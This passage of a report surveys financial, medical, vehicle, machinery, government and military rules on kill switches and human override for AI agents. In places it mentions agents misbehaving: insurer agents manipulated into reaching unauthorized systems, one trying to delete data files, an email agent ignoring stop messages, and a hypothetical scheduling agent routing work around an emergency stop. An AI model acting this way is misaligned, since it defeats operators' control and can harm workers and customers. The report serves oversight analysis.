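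A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty will stay as they are, but expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published in October and updated on 1 December, has since given firms examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and testing programmes.

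The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, has its own statement on model risk, SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, which leaves out many smaller banks. It doesn't mention agents, but its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a language model's decision to approve a refund could fall within it. The PRA expects banks to consider restricting a model that has serious flaws or performs badly. That gives a committee a reason to withdraw the refund agent later, but doesn't clearly require that the employee on duty be able to stop it immediately.

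The PRA's and FCA's binding operational resilience rules require firms within their scope to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible circumstances. If an agent runs one of those services, stopping the agent may stop the service. A bank with a working kill switch and no other way to process payments could therefore break the rules by using it. Duffus and May make a similar point about American banks, writing that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if management won't disable a failing system because the business would stop with it.

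The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). His call could suggest that existing rules don't guarantee one. But "AI kill switch" can mean a way to shut down the most powerful models everywhere, rather than a bank's ability to halt its own refund agent.

### Cutting a connection under DORA

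The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to expressly requiring human override in banking. It has applied since January 2025 and directly binds banks, payment companies, insurers and most other financial firms. It doesn't mention AI agents, but it regulates software running on computers and networks, which includes agents.

Article 9 requires firms to design their network connections so that they can be "instantaneously severed or segmented" to prevent contagion, especially between interconnected financial processes. If an Irish bank's agent sends refunds over a connection to the payment system, the bank should be able to cut that connection at once. This is close to a kill switch for a firm that needs to stop money leaving, and it doesn't depend on the model.

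However, the duty concerns the connection, so the agent could keep running after the connection is cut. It might email customers to promise refunds that never arrive. The bank might also comply by isolating a whole group of systems, including several that are working properly. A manager who has to cut off every card payment to stop one agent will hesitate, probably for too long.

Article 11 of DORA requires firms to activate containment plans without delay when an incident occurs. This duty clearly applies if an attacker has taken over the agent. It is less certain to apply if the agent approves claims it should reject, because DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's systems. A bank could argue that the agent's poor judgment did not compromise the security of its systems. A supervisor might reply that 500 wrong refunds have damaged the integrity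 of the bank's data, but the text doesn't settle the point.

Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for AI agents and other systems it buys or rents from suppliers, and it needs an exit plan for any that support critical or important functions. An exit plan lets the firm change suppliers over some months. To halt an agent the same day, the firm also needs either its own control over the connection or a contract that requires the supplier to halt it.

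### Approval in Hong Kong and Singapore

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, addressed generative AI in a circular on consumer protection in August 2024. It told banks to keep a "human in the loop" during the early stage of customer-facing uses. Banks should also, as far as practicable, let customers ask for a person to intervene in a decision. The circular would probably cover a refund agent that runs on a language model and deals with customers, although it doesn't focus on agents.

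This guidance covers individual decisions. A bank that checks every refund and reconsiders those that customers dispute can comply without a control that ends the agent's run. After the early stage, it may also be able to justify removing some of the checks.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed broader guidelines in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, expressly cover AI agents, and include human oversight among the controls for developing and using a system. MAS can't fine a firm for departing from its guidelines, but how well a firm follows them may affect how MAS assesses the firm's risk. That gives a Singaporean bank a reason to have an override even without an enforceable duty, because a supervisor has other ways to put pressure on a bank it considers risky.

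### Blocking a card or a bank login

Payments law contains an older kind of stop, which the customer triggers and the bank carries out. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must prevent further use of a card or other payment instrument once the customer reports its loss, theft, misappropriation or unauthorised use. The bank must also give customers a way to make these reports at any time.

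Suppose the kettle shop's invoice agent pays suppliers through the shop's bank login, and the owner finds that a criminal has taken control of the agent. She can phone the bank, which then has to block the login. The agent may keep running, but it can't pay anyone through that login.

If the agent has only made mistakes, the bank's duty is less clear. The shop gave the agent the login and told it to pay invoices, so the bank could say the use was authorised, even if the agent chose the invoices badly. In practice, the owner can usually still ask the bank to suspend access, but the regulations don't give her the same clear right to it.

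She also has to act before the payments reach the bank. A customer generally can't revoke a payment order after the bank has received it, though she can usually cancel a payment scheduled for a later date until the end of the previous business day. A stop at 3 pm on Tuesday could therefore prevent the invoice payments scheduled for Wednesday but not reverse those the agent made at noon.

These duties fall on the bank that issued the card or login. They don't require the shop, as deployer, to build any control of its own.

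### Insurance

An insurer's agent can do damage without paying a claim. DIGIT cites a case from the FSB's final report in which testing at a large life insurer showed that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Requiring approval for claim payments would not have caught either action, but revoking the agents' credentials would have blocked both if the other systems checked those credentials.

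In the United States, where the states regulate insurance, the main guidance is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted in December 2023. About half the states have issued a version of it. It defines AI systems to include those with varying levels of autonomy, so it covers agents without naming them. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, and insurers must follow that law even though the bulletin itself is only guidance.

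The NAIC expects insurers to have a written programme that governs their AI systems from design to retirement, with controls that match the risk to consumers. That risk depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision, so an insurer that lets an agent reject claims alone needs stronger controls than one whose staff make the decision. A way to stop the agent is an obvious option, but the insurer could also choose closer monitoring or let the agent approve claims but not reject them.

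European insurers have the firmer duty because DORA applies to them as well as to banks.

| Text | Status | Does it cover agents? | What it asks for | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | Yes, by name | Effective oversight; a kill switch is one option | The firm |
| US model risk guidance (2026) | Not binding | No, it excludes them | Nothing for agents | Nobody, for agents |
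| FCA conduct rule | Binding | Yes, as part of the business | Reasonable steps to control the business effectively | The senior manager |
| PRA SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Possibly, as models | Restrictions on flawed models | Banks that use internal models for capital |
| DORA | Binding | Yes, as software | Network connections that the firm can cut at once | The firm |
| HKMA circular | Guidance | Yes, if generative and customer-facing | A human in the loop at first; intervention on request | The bank |
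| MAS proposal | Proposed guidelines | Yes, by name | Human oversight | The financial institution |
| Payment Services Regulations | Binding | Only through the card or login they use | Blocking after a report | The issuing bank |
| NAIC bulletin | Guidance on binding law | Yes, as AI systems | Controls that match the risk | The insurer |

### How the industry reads the texts

Large banks don't seem to dispute that they should be able to stop an agent. On 22 July 2026, JPMorgan Chase answered the FSB's consultation with eight practices for governing agents, including one on circuit breakers and human override. The bank says firms should consider being able to "halt, suspend, constrain, override, or revoke an agent’s access, proportionate to risk".

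The bank's proposal goes further than the FSB's draft in setting out what should happen when an agent fails. A riskier agent should recognise when a service it depends on has broken down, avoid repeatedly retrying a failed step, and enter a controlled failure mode. Where appropriate, it should be able to return to a known safe state or hand the work to a person. The bank also suggests that firms ask what happens if the model provider changes the model or goes offline. For critical services, it suggests that firms decide in advance the thresholds for pausing an agent and the manual process that will replace it.

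But JPMorgan Chase doesn't want a rule requiring the same controls for every agent. It asks the FSB to let each firm choose controls based on its own risk assessment, using the words "should consider" rather than "must". It also rejects the idea that a person needs to step in immediately whenever a system produces something undesirable, as the June draft had suggested for offensive or illegal output. For less risky systems, it thinks occasional spot checks may be enough. That is reasonable for an agent that summarises meetings, but going by the bank's own list, an agent that pays refunds should probably have a way to stop it.

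The bank has an interest in flexible guidance, since it would have to comply with anything stricter. However, it suggests that policymakers expect vendors to maintain "baseline minimum controls", because a bank's control over a vendor's agent may depend on what the vendor provides. This would help when a bank has a duty to halt an agent but the vendor has not provided a way to do so.

JPMorgan Chase's submission is useful evidence that an override is a recognised precaution, but weaker evidence that prudent banks generally have one, which an American examiner might need to show. The bank describes many of these practices as nascent and not yet uniformly in place, and says it is building its own framework to support more advanced agents in future. It also objected to the "synthetic employees" label, which the FSB later dropped.

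British firms have complained more about unclear rules than about the burden of complying. In November 2025, UK Finance (2025), the trade body for banks and payment companies, told a forum of British regulators that agents need robust controls and adequate human oversight. It also said it was unclear, "at least for now", how existing principles apply to agents in several areas, including liability and human oversight.

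The FSB's practices and the FCA's expectations for agents both came later and may have resolved some of this uncertainty. Binding rules apply even where their meaning is uncertain, so a senior manager who isn't sure whether effective control requires a stop still has to take reasonable steps. Adding a stop will often cost less than an enforcement case over not having one.

### The Wolters Kluwer survey

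Some bank staff doubt that their institutions are ready to use a kill switch. Duffus and May, who both work for Wolters Kluwer, report that about 72% of the 230 American banking professionals in the company's survey felt least prepared for either regulatory reporting of AI failures or kill-switch protocols.

It is easy to read too much into that figure. "Least prepared" is relative, so someone at a bank with a decent kill switch could still choose that answer if the bank was better prepared in every other area. The respondents were individuals, and several may work for the same bank. Duffus and May don't give the wording of the question or explain how the company found its respondents. They also refer to AI models in general, so the answers may have little to do with agents. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services to banks, so it may benefit if they feel unprepared.

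The survey therefore can't show what share of banks lack an override, but it gives some reason to doubt that tested stop procedures are already standard in American banking.

Duffus and May attribute much of the problem to authority and contracts. They believe few banks have settled who may take a failing system offline, what should trigger that decision, and who then explains it to the regulator. Many banks can't produce a current list of where they use AI. Because banks usually buy their AI, the vendor often holds the power to switch it off. A manager appointed to stop the agent has no real authority over a vendor's system unless the contract gives the bank that right, which older software contracts typically don't.

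The same respondents ranked debt collection as the area where AI could harm customers most, about 10 percentage points ahead of credit and underwriting. Duffus and May suggest that customers in debt have the least protection and are often in distress. If a vendor's AI agent starts pressing some of them too hard, its refund totals and payment limits will look normal. The first sign may be a rise in complaints, which may go to the vendor. The vendor has no duty to pass them on to the bank unless the contract requires it.

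## Medical devices, vehicles and industrial machines

Texts about machines that can injure people deal with stopping and taking over more directly than most financial texts do, because a hospital can't take back an overdose, whereas a bank can often recover money that its agent sent to the wrong person. In Perez's incident study, where a stop was possible but absent, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technology for it, while cases of economic harm mostly lacked the legal authority.

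Most of these texts are written for machine manufacturers, but an AI agent is more likely to run on a remote server and send instructions to the machine.

### Automated drug delivery

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives advice on devices that adjust a patient's treatment by themselves. A closed-loop device, such as an insulin pump that responds to a glucose sensor, measures something in the patient's body, adjusts the treatment and measures again. The cycle resembles an AI agent's, with a control algorithm in place of the language model.

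Suppose a device controls the drug that keeps an intensive-care patient's blood pressure up, and the pressure sensor comes loose. If the device keeps adjusting the dose to false readings, it may give far too much. If it stops the drug, the patient's blood pressure may collapse. The device needs a fallback mode, a state it enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. The FDA gives the example of a device that alerts the user and continues the drug at a predetermined level. For this patient, that is probably safer than stopping the drug.

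While a device is in fallback mode, nothing should impede the user's ability to take over treatment safely. The FDA recommends that manufacturers consider how quickly a nurse can react, whether she can reach the necessary settings and what training she needs. They should also verify that users can do the tasks the fallback mode requires. The screen should show how much drug the patient has received, the history of vital signs, and why the mode changed. If the nurse later turns the automation back on, the device should prompt her to enter what she gave by hand, so that its safety limits account for those doses.

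This describes a takeover much more fully than the financial texts do, but it starts from a fault that the device has detected. A nurse may notice a problem that the device hasn't detected. The FDA expects clinicians to supervise and intervene, and recommends logging how often they do, but its advice on fallback modes doesn't by itself call for a stop button.

The guidance also warns that automation can hide the problem it is responding to. If the patient gets worse and the device keeps raising the dose, the blood pressure stays normal and the monitor's alarm never sounds. Without the device, staff would have noticed either the falling pressure or the need for more drug. The FDA therefore recommends displaying the current and past doses, with alarms if necessary. An office agent can hide trouble in the same way. If the kettle shop's agent refunds every complaint within seconds, the owner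 may see satisfied customers and miss that a whole batch of kettles is faulty.

Automatic limits cover some of what a supervisor might miss. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider capping the dose, how fast it changes, and the total over time, including any drug the body hasn't yet responded to. An anaesthesia device shouldn't deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the proportion in ordinary air.

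None of this binds manufacturers, and the FDA notes that "should" in its guidance means recommended, not required. But the FDA reviews many of these devices before they go on sale, and quality rules require manufacturers to control the design process. A manufacturer whose device made it hard for a nurse to take over would have to show that the device was safe anyway. That gives an FDA reviewer more leverage than an American bank examiner has, since the examiner must find a legal violation or a serious enough financial risk before making a demand.

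If an AI agent chose the infusion rate from the patient's readings, it would fit the definition of a closed-loop device. However, the guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and manufacturers that use machine learning are told to discuss their designs with the FDA. The guidance provides weaker coverage if a hospital's own agent reads the patient's notes and sends the device a new blood pressure target. The device could then work correctly towards the wrong target, without detecting a fault or entering fallback mode. The guidance addresses the device's manufacturer, who may not know that the hospital's agent exists.

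### When medical software acts instead of advising

Some medical software is exempt from device regulation because a professional makes the decision. Congress created this exemption by statute in 2016, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency interprets it.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the current version, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

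1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as heart traces or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't primarily rely on the software.

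Suppose an agent reads a patient's record and suggests three antibiotics, with reasons for each, and a doctor chooses one. That could meet all four conditions. If the agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy itself, the doctor gets no recommendation to consider or review before the agent acts. Such an agent seems to fail the third and fourth conditions, though the guidance doesn't mention it explicitly. An agent that prescribes automatically unless a doctor objects within ten minutes probably fails them too, because a busy doctor may never see the message.

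Even with a doctor present, software that only gives advice can lose the exemption if the advice is too urgent to review. The FDA counts software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff as a device, because staff are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias as one reason for this approach. Software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours also falls outside the exemption, while a similar tool for longer-term risk may avoid FDA enforcement.

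Losing the exemption doesn't create a duty to provide an override. It removes one way of avoiding device regulation, but software must still have a medical purpose to count as a device, so an agent that books appointments normally wouldn't. The manufacturer of a prescribing agent would have to meet the requirements for that class of device and might add an override to help show that the agent was safe. The exemption encourages a different control, since the easiest way to keep it is to leave the action to a professional.

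The FDA is considering whether agents need more than this, and on 18 August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) reports that the FDA paper divides software functions into those that give information, direct someone's action, act under a professional's supervision, or act with full autonomy. The FDA paper considers this level of activity together with the consequences of a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's examples, in which an agent that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

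FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also proposes testing whether agents recognise tool errors and stop for a human checkpoint before taking irreversible actions. This is close to requiring approval gates, but the paper makes clear that the agency isn't yet proposing any policy. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could take months or years, and that FDA's paper offers no separate framework for agents.

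In the meantime, the FDA can clear narrower products. In December 2025 it cleared one from UpDoc that works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A hospital can test a fixed protocol in advance, so this design depends less on someone catching the model's mistakes during use.

### Decisions that only a person may make

Texas takes a more restrictive approach to health insurance. Firms called "utilization review agents" decide whether treatment is medically necessary or appropriate before an insurer pays for it. State law bars these firms from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", and the state's insurance commissioner can inspect their use of these systems at any time.

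Giving a doctor a button to reverse the agent's rejections wouldn't make those rejections lawful, because a person has to make the adverse decision in the first place.

The law is less clear about how much the agent may help. An earlier draft, Schwertner and Cook's *S.B. No. 815*, would have prohibited using an automated system even to suggest or assist with an adverse decision. The enacted ban leaves out those words, so a firm can argue that its agent may flag a doubtful claim for a doctor who then decides. But if the doctor simply adopts whatever the agent flags, the commissioner could reply that the agent has partly made the decision.

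The ban also leaves the agent free to approve treatment, and does not require a way to stop it if it starts approving everything. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 requests a day, approves 900 and sends the other 100 to doctors, who need 15 minutes for each. Those reviews take 25 hours a day, which requires at least four full-time reviewers. A firm with only two will build up a backlog, and a patient may go without treatment even though nobody has formally refused it. California's law on health insurers' use of AI addresses such delays more explicitly, because it bars AI tools from delaying or denying care on grounds of medical necessity.

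### Taking back the steering wheel

Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. UN Regulation 157 applies a similar principle to automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over.

The driver can override the system by turning the steering wheel or by braking harder than the system does. The steering input has to be firm enough that a knee against the wheel doesn't trigger an override. This is a better design than relying on messages, which failed Summer Yue when her email agent ignored them. A frightened driver doesn't have to remember a command, because she can override the system with movements she would make anyway.

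However, the system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. The regulation therefore doesn't treat human control as always safer, since a driver who wakes up and steers sharply towards a lorry endangers everyone nearby.

Sometimes the system has to hand control back, for example because the motorway is ending. It then issues a transition demand, a warning to the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the warning. It slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to keep driving safely during that time.

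Regulation 157 is binding in countries that apply it under a 1958 United Nations agreement, which the United States hasn't joined. It works through type approval, in which a manufacturer shows that a vehicle design meets the requirements. A system that used an AI model to drive would have to meet the same requirements. An agent that only chose the destination would probably fall outside them, but the driver would still be protected because she could take the wheel from whatever was steering.

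An override can also determine who is responsible for an accident. Interface notes that Britain shifts liability from a self-driving car's user to its developer, but that liability can return to the user after adequate time or warning. It suggests treating AI agents similarly, so that an override could move responsibility back to the user if the user is able to intervene. Without that condition, an employee given a button and two seconds to press it would become the liability sponge that critics of the Uber case described.

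### Cars without a driver

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require the car to be able to bring itself to a stable stop when something goes wrong, which is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Passengers must have a way to request one. The manufacturer may also include a remote operator in its safety design, but the operator doesn't drive the car remotely. These rules bind manufacturers that seek EU approval.

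Germany goes further and requires a person to watch over the vehicle. Under its Road Traffic Act, a "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate the self-driving function at any time. If the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops, suggests a manoeuvre and waits for the supervisor to approve it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has ordered it. The vehicle's keeper, typically the company that runs the service, must make sure someone performs the supervisor's duties.

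This is one of the clearest express duties in any sector, and it applies to deployers as well as manufacturers. It requires an approval gate, a stop function and a safe state, and it requires staff to use them. If a taxi company had an AI agent dispatching its cars, the supervisor would still need to be able to deactivate each car. The law wouldn't necessarily require her to be able to stop the agent, which could keep assigning passengers to deactivated cars.

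Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send a manufacturer of driverless cars an electronic message marking an area, such as the streets around a fire. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The rule is binding and, unlike most oversight texts, sets a time limit. It also indirectly constrains an AI agent that dispatches the cars, because the manufacturer can't comply if its agent keeps sending them towards the fire.

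On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. It then misread the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was supposed to reduce the danger, but staying still would have been much safer. A remote operator could have prevented the dragging only by understanding the situation and acting within seconds.

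Remote staff can also get more requests than they can handle. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent their remote staff a surge of requests for confirmation, and some waited in the road and blocked traffic. Each request may have been sensible, but the power cut made many cars ask for help at once. A company with 500 agents and three supervisors could have the same problem if all the agents depend on one service and it fails.

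### Emergency stops on machines

The Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machinery sold in the European Union to have at least one emergency stop, and national laws make this binding on manufacturers. The Directive excludes weapons and machines built specially for military or police use.

The emergency stop control must be easy to see, quick to reach, and usable in every operating mode. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which may require different stop categories for different machines. Once pressed, it must keep the stop in force until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must allow a restart but not trigger one. The emergency stop is a backup for other protective measures, so a manufacturer can't leave the guards off a saw and rely on the stop instead.

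Machines are exempt from the emergency stop requirement if an emergency stop wouldn't lessen the risk, either because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time or because it wouldn't make it possible to take the special measures that the danger calls for. As an example of the first case, suppose a heavy wheel takes eight seconds to come to rest after the ordinary off switch cuts the power, and no practical brake would stop it sooner. A second button that also cut the power wouldn't shorten that time. Portable machines that people hold or guide by hand are also exempt.

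The exception removes the requirement for an emergency device but not for an ordinary stop control, so EU law still requires a way to bring the wheel to a complete stop. The same distinction would be useful for agents. If an agent sends one irreversible instruction a day, an emergency stop after the instruction won't reduce the harm, and an approval gate would help more. The company would still need an ordinary way to switch the agent off before the next day's instruction.

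The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies directly, without needing national laws, and keeps the emergency-stop requirement and its exceptions. If a machine's behaviour can change as it learns, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. The supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless tractor, must be able to stop it remotely or move it to a safe position.

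These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, including companies that combine several machines into one production line. EU law on work equipment, again through national legislation, separately requires employers to give workers machines that have a stop control and, where the hazards call for it, an emergency stop. An employer is therefore responsible for a missing required control even if the seller supplied the machine without it.

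An AI agent on an office server has no moving parts, so it isn't machinery, but the new Regulation treats software as a safety component if it performs a safety function and a company sells it separately. An agent that decides when a robot must slow down for a nearby worker could qualify, whereas one that only decides what the robot makes next normally wouldn't.

| Text | Status | Who has the duty or receives the advice | Does it cover an agent that directs the equipment? |
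|---|---|---|---|
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Guidance | Device manufacturers | Only if the agent is part of the device |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Guidance on a binding statute | Developers of medical software | Yes, if its function is medical, but without an express override duty |
| Texas insurance ban | Binding | Firms that review treatment | Yes, for adverse decisions; there is no equipment |
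| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where a country applies it | Car manufacturers | Only if it does the driving |
| EU rules on fully automated vehicles | Binding | Vehicle manufacturers | Only if it is part of the driving system |
| German Road Traffic Act | Binding | Manufacturers, keepers and technical supervisors | The car must be stoppable, but not necessarily a separate agent |
| California's two-minute rule | Binding | Manufacturers of driverless cars | Indirectly, if it dispatches the fleet |
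| EU machinery law | Binding | Mainly manufacturers | Usually only the machine |
| EU work equipment law | Binding through national law | Employers | Usually only the machine |

### A scheduling agent and a factory robot

Suppose a kettle factory has a robot arm that loads steel sheets into a press. A scheduling agent reads the orders and sends the robot's controller a new job every 30 seconds, specifying which stored program to run. The agent runs on a software company's servers. The robot has an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the agent.

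The agent selects a program for larger sheets than those in the rack, so the arm swings too far and knocks the rack over. A worker presses the red stop button. The robot stops and stays stopped whatever the agent sends, because a stop takes priority over a start command.

The agent, however, is still running. It receives an error and may treat the stop like any other fault and try to work around it. It could send the same job to a second robot across the hall, where another worker is standing beside an identical rack. It also keeps adding jobs to the first robot's queue. If clearing up takes ten minutes, 20 jobs will be waiting when the worker releases the button. Releasing the button can't restart the robot by itself, but the next person to press "start" may start all 20.

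Machinery law requires the stop controls on machines designed to work together to also stop related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. If an AI agent directs two robots that feed the same press, the stop button should probably stop both, but it may stop only one if they work separately. In either case, the button doesn't have to stop the agent, since the danger comes from the machines that carry out its instructions.

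The robot's manufacturer has a duty to provide the emergency stop, and the factory has a duty to its workers. The software company would normally have neither duty. From January 2027, manufacturers must design machines so that a connected remote device doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. A controller that accepts jobs from an agent should therefore check that each job is safe for the sheets in the rack. If the factory connects an agent in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for, and this creates a new hazard that needs extra protective measures, the factory may have substantially modified the machine. It would then take on the manufacturer's duties for the change.

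An employer's general duty to protect workers may require more than the machinery rules do. If the agent can send dangerous jobs to any robot in the hall, a safety inspector could reasonably ask how the employer would stop all the robots. The employer might answer that workers are protected without stopping the agent because each robot's controller rejects unsafe jobs. If a robot has just knocked over a rack, that answer is convincing only if the controller's check covers the mistake that caused the accident.

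The factory should also connect the emergency stop to the agent program. When a worker pressed the button, the program would refuse further tool calls to every robot and hold the queue until someone had checked it. This link must supplement the robot's own stop, which must still work if the network fails. The factory also needs a separate control for stopping the agent when no robot is in danger. That control should normally withhold the next job and let each arm finish its movement. Purchasing staff will still have to cancel any steel the agent has already ordered.

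## Government agencies, defence and critical infrastructure

The rules on machines and medical devices rarely mention AI. Governments have also issued documents specifically about AI, but each applies to only one part of government or the economy. US civilian agencies must follow a White House memorandum, the US armed forces have a directive on autonomous weapons, and companies that run power stations and water plants have guidance from national cybersecurity agencies.

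### American civilian agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), directs federal agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used to decide who keeps a federal benefit, diagnose patients, or move robots that could seriously injure someone. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the requirements just by having an employee sign off on the results.

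The memorandum requires agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". Suppose a housing agency has an AI agent that checks whether tenants still qualify for rental assistance and stops the payments of those who don't. A monthly report to staff wouldn't be enough, but the agency could comply by having a caseworker approve each termination or by letting a manager suspend the agent. The memorandum therefore comes close to expressly requiring an override, but it leaves the form to the agency and doesn't specifically require a way to stop the agent.

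A second sentence requires an "appropriate fail-safe" that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only when practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. A fail-safe can work without a person. For example, the housing agency could program its system to keep paying when a tenant's records are incomplete, which would protect many tenants without giving anyone control over the agent. The memorandum also accepts that human approval is sometimes impractical, such as when an AI safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm, but the agency must still work out suitable oversight for that mechanism.

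Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI functionality. An agency that can't intervene in its AI agent's work therefore has to be able to switch the agent off, at least eventually. The duty covers only the AI, so the housing agency would keep its payment system running and return the eligibility checks to staff. If it no longer has enough staff for that, discontinuing the agent safely will be difficult.

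An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. An agency might be able to justify waiving a requirement for an approval gate that delays emergency warnings. Waiving a requirement for a stop button would be much harder to justify, because the button causes no delay until someone presses it.

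Pilot programmes are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't define "limited". The exemption is more worrying for a year-long trial in one city than for a trial with 50 volunteers.

 Agencies are also likely to know least about an agent's faults while they are still piloting it.

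OMB enforces these requirements through reviews and reporting. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a tenant who wrongly loses her assistance can't use it to sue the agency for lacking an override. She should still be able to get a timely human review and appeal.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memorandum (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. This shared origin may explain why required risk practices survived the change of administration.

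Australia's advice to its own agencies on stopping AI agents is more explicit than the duty that binds American agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that an agency can quickly halt an agent and restore the last known safe state. But the addendum is best-practice guidance, and according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, it leaves the existing requirements of the government's AI technical standard in place.

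### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the armed forces and the rest of the department. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it divides weapons into categories with different degrees of operator control.

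| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Can the operator end an attack once the weapon is active? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Not necessarily; the category includes "fire and forget" missiles |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Yes, by definition, before damage becomes unacceptable |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | The definition doesn't guarantee it |

Only the operator-supervised category includes a human override in its definition. A ship's defensive gun might belong in that category if it fires at incoming missiles by itself and an officer can make it stop firing.

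Human judgment can also come entirely before the attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy tanks in a certain valley for one hour. She uses her judgment when she chooses the valley, the hour and the kind of target. Under the directive, if the drone can't complete its attack within the limits she intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. If the enemy is jamming the drone's radio, it can't get that input, so it must end the attack automatically, without a human override.

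Twenty minutes later she learns that refugees have entered the valley. The drone is still operating within its limits, and she may have no way to recall it. The officials who approved the weapon are responsible for determining whether its design allowed an appropriate level of judgment.

Two other provisions come closer to requiring an override. The directive requires weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate their functions, but it doesn't specify that deactivation must work after launch. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to these weapons, also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is close to an express duty, but it covers only unintended behavior. The commander's drone is still doing what she intended, although the situation in the valley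 has changed.

Militaries have a reason not to guarantee an override in every case, because a recall signal needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or imitate. If a weapon had to turn back whenever it lost the link, jamming would be an easy defence against it. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless criticised the department for keeping the "appropriate levels" wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Some critics prefer a standard such as "meaningful human control", which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists among several rival terms.

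The directive also gives designers a reason to include an override. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against certain attacks and fire only at equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the general policy on human judgment.

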